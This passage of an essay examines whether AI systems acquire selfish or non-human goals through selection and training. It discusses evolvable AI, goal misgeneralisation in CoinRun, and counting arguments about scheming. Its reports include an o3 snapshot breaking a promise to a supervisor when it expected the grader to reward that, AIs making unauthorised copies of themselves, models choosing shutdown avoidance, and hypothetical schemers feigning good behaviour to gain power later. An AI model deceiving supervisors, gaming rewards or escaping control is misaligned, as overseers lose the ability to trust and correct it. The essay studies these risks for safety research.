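The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but so does dog breeding. The evidence that selection produces selfish creatures comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from breeding.

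Following biologists, Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems were fully domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote, because people decided what to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

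AI development also differs from ordinary evolution in how new variants arise. A squirrel gets its genes from two parents and differs from them only slightly. Engineers borrow ideas from rival companies, sometimes redesign a system from the ground up, and can partly foresee what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich still consider the choice of which variants survive more important than where the variants come from.

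A domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army might want lethal machines. Selection also depends on what breeders can detect, and an AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness to avoid being discarded. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would have to be selfish already to do this, so the possibility cannot explain how selfishness evolved. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but they set aside the possibility that an AI's first wish to survive could be an instrumental goal that did not come from evolution.

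They also argue that market competition need not make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They accept that AI will be harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and even its makers do not understand its inner workings, but they see no reason why either difficulty would favour selfish systems in particular. Airlines, however, learned from crashes that everyone could see, and there is no such pressure against a fault hidden well enough to escape testing.

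Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems competed for resources and reproduced for many generations without human supervision, they would probably come to resist being switched off, and that this would be a grave danger. Both sides therefore accept that an AI's goals depend on the selection process that shapes it, but they disagree about which process AI is going through.

### The 2026 dispute over evolvable AI

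In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in *Evolvable AI* that current trends may soon produce AI systems capable of genuine Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. In experiments with digital ecosystems such as Tierra, where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, even very simple programs have evolved cheating, parasitism and deception.

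A newer experiment shows that such evolution can start without any program written to reproduce. Richards (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, began with random programs of 32 bytes each. Programs that evaluated a polynomial correctly got more chances to interact with others. Random changes and interactions between pairs of programs led to both self-copying and mathematical ability. When Richards added what he calls metabolic constraints, programs became more likely to evolve to stop early during the mathematical test but keep running during interactions, when they could copy themselves. Selection had made the programs behave differently when tested, even though they understood nothing and weren't deceiving anyone.

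Müller and colleagues think some current AI research methods are moving closer to an ecosystem scenario. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to write new versions of them, and tests each version. Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a reply to their paper. He points out that the agents survive mainly by doing well on programming tests that people chose, which makes the process a form of breeding.

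Müller and colleagues also doubt that the comparison with animals is reassuring. Farmers bred cows for milk and dogs for their coats, and neither trait made the animals harder to control. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, the trait that lets people control other species. Their institute's press release, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, adds that selection for intelligence will make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape. Boudry replies that chess computers now far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. He is right that ability does not bring a wish to escape, but an agent that can write code and handle accounts, unlike a chess program, would have skills useful for escaping if it ever had a reason to.

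They also disagree about models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues think a world in which hobbyists, companies and criminals all make their own variants resembles an ecosystem more than a farm. Platforms may favour variants that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour those that evade filters. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops for their own purposes without any central plan. If criminals breed harmful AI, he says, the harm comes from what the criminals want. This is a good answer to the charge that the AI itself has become selfish, but it doesn't make the harm to victims any smaller.

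The problem is more serious if copies are already reproducing on their own and people try to delete them. Suppose there are 10,000 copies, ten of which are good at hiding. Each sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of those that hide, and the survivors then multiply back to the original number. The share that can hide rises from 0.1% to about 5% after one sweep, 71% after two and 99% after three. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in the same way. Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete control over the reproduction of AI systems, because imperfect control selects for the systems that escape it.

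Boudry accepts this and thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral, by accident or because somebody releases them. But he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, he argues, and well-behaved AIs could help hunt the feral ones. He concedes in a footnote that our own ancestors drove several large animal species to extinction, but attributes this to their being much more intelligent than the species they competed with. His optimism therefore depends on feral AIs facing capable opponents.

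Boudry also published a short version of his case in the journal that had carried the original paper, and its authors replied that July. *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour and are likely to miss rare failures. For example, if a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, a trial of 10,000 uses has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures. The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers to make unauthorised copies. In October, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported a warning from Anthropic that self-replicating AI would arrive soon, but judged the threat less novel than it seems.

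In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged animals by outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, but a badly bred dog can harm only a few people, while one faulty AI model may serve millions. His main objection is that language models only appear to deceive, just as a chatbot can appear to be in love. A moth with false eyes on its wings deceives birds because doing so helped its ancestors reproduce, but language models produce deceptive text because they learned from human writing. Whether they are copied in future does not depend on whether they fool anyone.

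This is a good argument against explaining today's deceptive outputs by natural selection among AI systems. It does not show that the outputs serve no goal, because a system may acquire goals in training, as people do while growing up, according to shard theory. Boudry believes that AI systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them, but, like Raza, he treats training as if it were programming.

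Self-copying alone does not amount to evolution, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge. If all the copies are identical, there is nothing to select. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five properties of a system:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
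- whether anything changes them along the way
- whether rewards, popularity or the avoidance of detection favour some versions over others
- whether it has access to resources such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots

The list shows that a lineage of AI agents could evolve without changes to the enormous network each agent runs on. The agents would only need to pass on different instructions or memories, which are much smaller and easier to change. Rana and Singh want developers to record how versions descend from one another, and to bar agents from acquiring computing power or releasing new versions without supervision.

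AI systems might instead direct their own development. Boudry and Friederich suggest that a superintelligent AI would plan its successors rather than leave them to blind selection. Planning does not ensure a good result, because the standard that guides the plan may be mistaken. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which compares Darwinian evolution with development that agents direct themselves, warns that more capable systems may move faster towards whatever a mistaken standard rewards, without correcting the standard.

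An AI that escaped human control would begin with whatever dispositions its training had given it, and would keep them as long as they did not interfere with copying itself. Similarly, as one reader of Boudry's brooms essay pointed out, feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred.

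## How training gives goals to a system that starts with none

A language model begins as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, with random values. At first it continues any sentence with gibberish, and assuming it has a goal would not help predict its output. By the end of training, the same network may answer letters, refuse to help with a burglary and work for hours on software. If it has goals by then, they came from its design, the text and examples it learned from, or the scores it received.

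### Before the first lesson

Even before training, the random network has an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. This bias comes from the engineers' choice of an architecture, which is the plan by which the weights combine, and a rule for adjusting the weights.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to run through mazes to a yellow diagonal line. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training favoured colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained networks to find coloured shapes in similar mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Neither team had tried to build in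 a preference, so the difference presumably came from details such as the design of the networks and the look of the objects.

### Predicting human text

In pretraining, the network learns to predict text as developers adjust its weights to reduce a number called the loss:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the word at position t, T is the number of words, and p is the probability that the network assigns to each word, given the words before it. Real models use pieces of words as well as whole ones. Suppose the text is "She found a wallet and took it to the police". With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, an untrained network gives "police" a probability of about 1 in 50,000, and the loss at that word is 10.8. If a trained network gives it a probability of 1 in 2, the loss is 0.69. After each batch of text, a computer works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise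 or lower the loss, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers it.

This formula does not favour any state of the world. A network can reduce its loss just as well by predicting a murderer's confession as by predicting a sermon. But knowing what people want helps it predict what they will write. *The persona selection model*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, describes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A model that had only been pretrained ended the story with David giving her a lukewarm reference. To write that, it needed some representation of what each character wanted. By learning to predict text, it had learned about many goals, though none was clearly its own.

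Human text also influences what a model tends to do. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch and varied only what the training text contained about AI. They then presented the models with situations that had two possible actions, one of which served an aim such as avoiding shutdown against the developers' wishes.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Share of bad actions chosen |
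|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% |
| Mostly removed | 31% |
| Ordinary, plus invented documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% |
| Ordinary, plus invented documents about AIs behaving well | 9% |

The invented documents made up only about 1% of the text. On questions from sources they did not cover, the documents about good behaviour still cut the share of bad choices from 40% to 6%, while those about bad behaviour made no difference. The benefit also lasted through later training. After the first and last models received identical further training and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first chose the bad action 34% of the time and the last 9%. The models only picked between written options, so the study is better evidence about tendencies than about goals. But it shows that a machine without human ancestors can pick up habits from what humans write, including what they write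 about machines.

### Examples and rewards

Developers next train the model on example conversations in which an assistant answers well. The loss has the same form as before but counts only the assistant's words:

loss = −average of ln π(y | x)

Here x is a request, y is the example answer, and π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to that answer. Whoever writes the answers therefore has a large influence on the model, and the writer may be another AI.

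Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained copies of a small model on two public collections of examples, then asked them about immigration. One collection, WildChat, contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that often avoided taking sides. Training on it raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the training. Training on the other collection, Alpaca, raised that probability by only 1 point but made answers in favour of immigration 15 points more likely. The researchers then trained the models on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, as developers often do. This usually changed the models' stances little, because both answers in a pair tended to express similar values. It had more effect when the researchers made pairs that clearly differed in values.

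In reinforcement learning, the model has no example to copy. A computer adjusts the weights, written together as θ, according to the score that a grader gives the model's own answer:

new θ = old θ + α × (R − b) × ∇ ln π(y | x)

R is the reward for the answer, b is a typical reward, and α sets the size of the step. The last part, the gradient, is the direction to move the weights to make that answer more likely. If answers to a request typically score 0.4, the update makes an answer that scores 1 more likely, in proportion to 0.6, and makes one that scores 0 less likely, in proportion to 0.4.

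Human standards enter again through the grader. It may be a program that checks whether code works, a network that predicts which answers human raters would prefer, or a model that compares answers with written principles. Developers often also penalise the model for moving too far from the answers it gave before this stage. Because of this penalty, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the process as redistributing probability among answers the model could already produce.

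In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which this selection is easy to see. They taught it to answer as either of two characters, Alice or Bob, with about equal probability. Alice answers science questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, and the model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. The model still had the knowledge to answer the questions labelled B, but training had selected a character who refuses them.

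They also analyse a simplified model made of fixed dispositions. Each disposition's share of the mixture depends on a score, which training changes at the rate

share × (its average reward − the average reward of the whole mixture)

Suppose 60% of the mixture is honest, 30% is honest only when someone is checking, and 10% is careless. If someone checks every answer in training, the first two dispositions earn 1 and the careless one earns 0, so the average is 0.9. Their shares then change at rates of 0.06, 0.03 and −0.09. Training suppresses carelessness, but it also increases the honest disposition's share faster than that of the disposition that is honest only when checked, although both earn the same reward. If their starting shares were swapped, the second would grow faster. Real models are not mixtures of fixed characters, but the calculation shows how the tendencies a model learns from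 human text could determine which goal training strengthens most when several earn the same reward.

### Why reward need not become the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, one of the writers behind shard theory, argues that a system trained with rewards need not want rewards. In the update rule, the reward only sets the size and direction of the change to the system's parameters.

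Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to bin the rubbish, such as recognising it and reaching for it. If the robot later discovers the button, it has no obvious reason to seize it, because thoughts about the button played no part in its earlier decisions. It might avoid pressing the button, because pressing it could train the robot to care about the button and leave rubbish where it is.

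Training for reward also favours seeking anything that reliably goes with reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, a robot that seeks red things gets as much reward as one that seeks bins. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people mostly want things such as food and love. Reward itself could still become a goal. If a robot chose an action because it expected a reward, and the reward came, training would strengthen that way of choosing too.

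### The moving coin

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the left of each level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right.

In the 2022 version of their study, Langosco and colleagues gave their agent 10 points for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the monsters but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over to the new situation but the intended goal did not.

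An agent that only runs right will hit some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared a trained agent with a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right. On 50,000 new levels, the agent got the coin 59.1% of the time and the program 55.5%. The small difference may only reflect the agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

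Langosco and colleagues also investigated what the agent had learned to pursue. One part of the agent chose moves, and another estimated future reward. The estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases, leaving the area where its estimates were highest. This suggests that the part choosing moves had learned to go right, while the part estimating reward had learned something different.

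In another of their games, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which required a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys, which began as an instrumental goal, now looked more like a final one.

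### Attempts to fix the ambiguity

A little variety in training can make an agent much more likely to learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their agent by placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

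Training may still produce the wrong goal when only a few examples distinguish it from the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in one corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1 maze in 100, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1% of the possible score. Training that stops within 1% of the best score could therefore produce such a mouse, though this doesn't prove that it is likely to.

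Their remedy is to keep training the mouse on mazes where its score falls furthest below the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese will then face many mazes with the cheese away from the corner. They prove that an ideal version of this training prevents the problem. Current versions reduce it but sometimes fail. The method also requires developers to create cases that expose the wrong goal and score them correctly, which is much easier when the intended goal is reaching cheese than when it is being honest.

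Armstrong and colleagues instead let their agent explore new levels without rewards and form two guesses about what had earned the reward in training. A person then picked the right guess by comparing two pictures, after which the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. Without that help, an agent that tried to satisfy both guesses got it in 65.4%.

Brown and Young studied how one round of training affects the next. They trained 108 agents to seek one or two kinds of object in turn, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents had fairly consistent preferences even in these unfamiliar situations. In about 90% of the pairs held back for checking, scores for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first round often survived the second, and reversing the order of the rounds could change the result considerably. This supports,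 on a small scale, the claim that a system's goals depend on its training, since changing the agents' training also changed their apparent goals.

Language models can also make the CoinRun mistake. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the right answer in training was always option A, and models learned to choose by position instead of by answer. They also did this on kinds of questions they had not been trained on. Further training with the right answers in varied positions reversed the habit, though unevenly.

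### When the grader becomes the goal

A developer can separate the coin from the end of the level by moving the coin. It is much harder to separate doing what the developer intended from doing whatever the grader will reward, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgments will score well in any training exercise.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a test for reward-seeking outside ordinary training. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. According to one set, graders reward finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers used documents because a model might recognise a statement in its instructions as a test. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool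 it needed to finish its task.

The researchers tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that they reward honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model's honesty depend more on which behavior it had learned would be rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, describes a user asking the late snapshot for a random odd number. A stray note indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the snapshot answered 4.

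Turner later revised part of the 2022 argument on the blog TurnTrout. Turner had assumed that a system would learn other goals before it knew anything about reward. But a language model learns about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner still denies that reward becomes the goal by definition, and cites an experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

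The o3 results do not contradict this, because Turner's test is whether a system would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing it without reward. In the promise experiment, the model usually broke its promise in the condition where finishing the task also meant gaining the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues also do not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal.

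### Raising a machine like a child

If training can instil the wrong goal, it may seem better to raise a machine like a child, with kindness, lessons and correction. In 1950 Turing proposed educating a child machine, and people still suggest this as a way to make an AI good.

In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, another page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares develop their objection that the effect of an upbringing depends on the brain that receives it. Scolding may make a child feel ashamed, but it has no such effect on a network unless the network's design or earlier training makes it respond that way. They argue that even the difference between a kind child and a cruel one lies within the range the human brain allows. They also cite the Soviet attempt to create a perfectly selfless "New Soviet Man", which failed because human nature was less malleable than its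 planners thought.

The Soviet example shows that a pupil's starting point matters. Soviet citizens already had human drives that could resurface, but a random network has none, so the example doesn't show that a machine would resist becoming kind. The lack of drives is a different problem for the proposal, because praise and affection act on drives that the network doesn't have yet.

A model that has finished pretraining has learned from far more writing than any child could read, and can respond to praise much as people in that writing do. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to return to habits from pretraining when developers train them further. Much of what shapes a model has already happened by the time a developer can hold a conversation with it, so choosing the text for pretraining may matter more than teaching the model kindly afterwards.

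### Imitating a value and having one

Yudkowsky and Soares add that learning to imitate human traits does not mean acquiring them. An AI that imitates a drunk person does not become drunk, because drunkenness requires alcohol in the blood. But some abilities are hard to imitate without having them. A model that can reliably complete equations like "347 × 28 = 9,716" for numbers it has never seen together must be able to multiply.

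Whether a model that imitates caring about someone actually cares depends on what caring means. If caring requires a feeling, a model could imitate it perfectly and still lack it. If it means being reliably moved by that person's interests when choosing what to do, a good enough imitation might be real care. The second meaning matters more for predicting what an AI will do.

*The persona selection model* supports the view that imitation can give a model working versions of human values. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's summary, also titled *The persona selection model*, compares discussing the Assistant's goals to discussing Hamlet's, and reports that "human-like behavior appears to be the default". If so, developers may get some humanlike goals without having to instil them,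 contrary to the improbability claim. Unlike Hamlet, the Assistant can send emails and write software, so its goals can have real effects.

The researchers leave open whether the character explains everything the system does. The network might have its own aims and play the Assistant only to achieve them. Or it might resemble an operating system, which runs the Assistant but wants nothing itself. Longer reinforcement learning might also change the character. In a discussion of *The persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong, one reader quotes a scenario in which an AI first gathers resources to be helpful, and later gathers them for their own sake because reasoning it through each time takes effort. The agent that kept collecting useless keys had gone through a similar change on a much smaller scale.

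Good behaviour in familiar situations doesn't show whether a model has acquired a value or is only performing it. We can tell that an actor playing Macbeth doesn't want the crown because he behaves differently once he leaves the stage. The equivalent test for a model is a situation in which acting on the value would mean doing one thing, while seeking reward or staying in character would mean doing another.

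A researcher could test for this by extending the promise experiment. Some copies of a model would learn that graders reward protecting a stranger, and others that graders reward ignoring the stranger to finish the task. Each copy would then work on an unfamiliar task that put a stranger at risk, with no sign of grading. If all the copies protected the stranger, and found a new way to do so when the obvious one was blocked, this would be good evidence that the model had acquired a concern for others that did not depend on reward. If only the first group did, they were probably trying to please the grader. By this standard, the late snapshot of o3, taken before its safety training, had not come to value honesty firmly.

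It would be harder to rule out that the model was playing a caring character. The researcher could give other copies documents about how AI assistants behave and see whether their treatment of the stranger changed. But those documents might change the model's values as well as its idea of the role, just as stories can change what a child cares about. The models that Tice and colleagues trained on stories of well-behaved AIs could have learned either to be good or to play the part of a good AI. Asking them to play a villain while they controlled something real would help to distinguish the two, because a model that had acquired the value should speak the villain's lines but refuse to do real harm.

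## From possible goals to likely goals

Someone can accept that a machine could have almost any goal, and that its training determines which one, without knowing what goal to expect. The improbability claim is that the goal will probably not be humanlike unless developers make it so. People often defend this claim by arguing that very few possible goals are humanlike, so a machine will probably end up with one of the others.

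### The map of possible minds

The best-known picture behind this reasoning is a map of possible minds in Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008). All human beings fit into a tiny dot. An ellipse around the dot contains minds that may be much cleverer than ours but are still people as we understand the word, and a larger region around that contains whatever such people might become. The rest of the map holds every other possible mind. The dot is small because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ much in design. Bostrom asks readers to picture the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill side by side, and suggests that they might be unable to tell which was whose. AIs need not share a design, and Yudkowsky thinks two of them might have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

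Yudkowsky considers every mind that a trillion bits (binary digits) could describe. A claim that something is true of all these minds has 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false, and a claim that it is true of at least one has as many chances to be true. He concludes that people should resist generalising about all possible minds. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* repeats the argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices, and adds that we can still think about what most minds would be like.

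The map therefore supports the possibility claim but provides little evidence about likelihood. Most of the Earth's surface is ocean, yet almost everyone is on land. To guess where someone is, it helps far more to know how people come to be where they are than to know the area of the Pacific.

Distances on the map of possible minds are uncertain too. Yudkowsky's evidence that people resemble petunias is that the cells of both contain the same molecular machine, ATP synthase. A reader, Phil Goetz, replied that every English document contains the word "the", which does not make *Hamlet* more like a restaurant menu than like a foreign play. A language model has no cells, but it has learned from our books, so its distance from humans on the map depends on which similarities are counted.

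### Counting the goals that fit training

The crudest counting argument predicts that an AI won't have humanlike goals because most possible goals aren't humanlike. The same reasoning would imply that nobody could build a car, because almost no arrangement of car parts is a car. A better version counts only the goals that would let a model do well in training. Yudkowsky and Soares use this version in their online supplement, where they argue that an AI might pursue something other than what its developers trained it to pursue because there are many ways to perform well in training.

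The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a version of this argument in detail in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He uses "schemer" to mean a model that does well in training as part of a plan to get power later, for itself or for other AIs.

1. To score well without scheming, a model needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards collecting gold coins, the model has to want gold coins, the reward itself, or something that nearly always goes with them.
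2. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because doing well in training could serve any of these goals.
3. So there are more possible schemers that score well than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacks the last step, pointing out that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything general. Its example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible sums and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of ways to fill in a complete table of answers has more than 430 million digits. Almost all the tables that get the 992 training sums right are wrong nearly everywhere else. Counting tables would therefore lead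 us to expect the network to fail on new sums, but real networks get many of them right.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues made networks that fail in this way by rewarding them for bad answers outside the training examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Their weights were often close to those of good networks, yet ordinary training instead produced a network that was right 98.5% of the time on new examples.

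Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour one. The rule works for the six faces of a die because people make dice to behave that way. If we applied it to the angle at which a die comes to rest, we would expect dice to balance on their corners.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox, an old puzzle. Someone draws a random straight line across a circle, from edge to edge, and we want the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The probability is 1/3 if the person joins two random points on the edge, 1/2 if they pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if they pick the line's midpoint at random from the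 whole disc. The question has no answer until we know how the person draws the line. In the same way, the share of goals that are humanlike depends on whether we count goals, programs or settings of a network's weights, and training may not treat any of these as equally likely.

One reader objected that almost any measure of possible goals would give friendly ones a tiny share, unless somebody designed it to favour them. The post's author replied that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges similarly compares counting arguments about AI to those of creationists, who calculate that working proteins are too rare to have arisen at random.

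These replies show that the number of possible outcomes alone is not enough to predict what a selection process will produce. They do not show that training selects humanlike goals, and evolution has produced venom and parasites as well as legs. The addition example is also limited, because a new sum is much like the old ones and a schemer would get it right too. The worry about goals is that a machine may act differently when it has opportunities it never had in training.

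Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right thing to count. Counting them would make more sense if a network stored its goal in a separate part that controlled everything else, but they think training is unlikely to produce one. In their view, a network learns many habits that particular situations trigger, and people may later describe those habits as a goal. They give the example of a frog that snaps at flies. Evolution could not select for a frog that wanted flies over one that wanted small black dots, but this made no difference because most of the dots were flies. They conclude that a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has the right aim in every sense that matters.

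That is true only while the situations stay the same, and the CoinRun agent went wrong when they changed. But one reader of Belrose and Pope's essay noted that a few varied training levels fixed most of that problem, although countless bizarre goals would also have fitted those levels.

### Carlsmith's weaker argument

Carlsmith had not accepted the step from counting possible goals to predicting likely ones either. He imagines trying to guess where a man called Bob went for dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants may not matter. Training might similarly favour one whole class of models over another.

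Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so we should take scheming seriously unless we have a good reason to rule it out. This argument still relies partly on counting. A model could also do well in training because it wanted its developers to get a pay rise, but Carlsmith does not give this possibility similar weight, because it would take one very particular goal. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled.

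Belrose and Pope reply that people could have argued just as hazily that networks would fail on new examples. But that was a reasonable worry before anyone had tried large networks, and it took experiments to settle it. The networks' success on new examples is some evidence about how training works in general, but a schemer would also do well in those experiments, so other evidence has to settle how likely scheming is. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's estimate, which he says came from his gut, was about 25% for a model trained by the methods of 2023 that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation.

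Carlsmith also explains how training could avoid producing a schemer even if scheming goals vastly outnumbered all others. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal, and each step of training can eliminate half of the goals that remain. A hundred steps would then be enough, and a large training run may have more than a million. This works only if scheming makes a model score worse, which Carlsmith thinks is plausible, because a schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its plan and keep checking whether the time has come to act. His rough calculation supposes that a model can take 10,000 steps of thought in a row and that a schemer spends ten of them deciding to behave well. That is 0.1% of its thinking, which he guesses would outweigh whatever it could save by having a simpler goal.

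### A worked example

Steven Byrnes wrote in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". Suppose, for example, that the developers' intended goal takes 10 bits to describe, and that 4,096 rival goals take 20 bits each.

If every goal is equally likely, the odds are 4,096 to 1 in favour of the rivals. If each goal instead has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, every extra bit halves the weight. The intended goal then has a weight of 2^−10, or 1/1,024. Each rival has a weight of 2^−20, and all the rivals together have 4,096 × 2^−20, or 1/256, so the odds fall to 4 to 1.

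The weighting is also a kind of counting. Suppose a machine stores its goal in 20 binary digits and somebody fills them in at random. Each of the 4,096 rival goals requires all 20 digits to be right, so only one setting produces it. The intended goal requires only the first 10 digits to be right, and the other 10 can be anything, so 2^10, or 1,024, settings produce it. The odds of a rival are therefore 4,096 to 1,024, or 4 to 1 again.

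A network that learns addition may be similar. A simple rule leaves most of the network's weights free to vary, so many more settings could carry it out than could produce any particular table of wrong answers. Byrnes concludes that proper counting never implied that networks would fail on new examples. Another reader asked what counting contributes once simplicity determines how much weight each possibility gets. Both matter in this example, since the number of rivals favors them by a factor of 4,096 and their length counts against them by a factor of 1,024.

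Training changes which goals an AI is likely to have. Suppose developers add examples in which three out of every four rival goals would lead to different behaviour from the intended goal, and training eliminates those rivals. If a second round eliminates the same proportion of those left, one in sixteen of the original rivals will remain.

| Stage | Rivals left | Odds for the rivals, all goals equal | Odds for the rivals, weighted by length |
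|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4,096 | 4,096 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| After the first examples | 1,024 | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| After the second examples | 256 | 256 to 1 | 1 to 4 |

The weighting gives the intended goal an 80% chance. But suppose the remaining 256 rival goals belong to schemers, which would behave as intended in any training example. However many more examples of the same kind the developers added, the odds of a schemer would stay at 1 to 4. To change those odds, training would have to put schemers at a disadvantage. For example, if a schemer needed three extra bits of machinery to plan its deception, its weight would fall by a factor of eight, and the odds would become 1 to 32.

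The answer depends heavily on the length of each goal's description, and there is no agreed unit for measuring it. A goal with a short description in one programming language may have a long one in another. Belrose and Pope add that if we choose a language that gives short descriptions to likely goals, then "simple" just means "likely" and the argument is circular.

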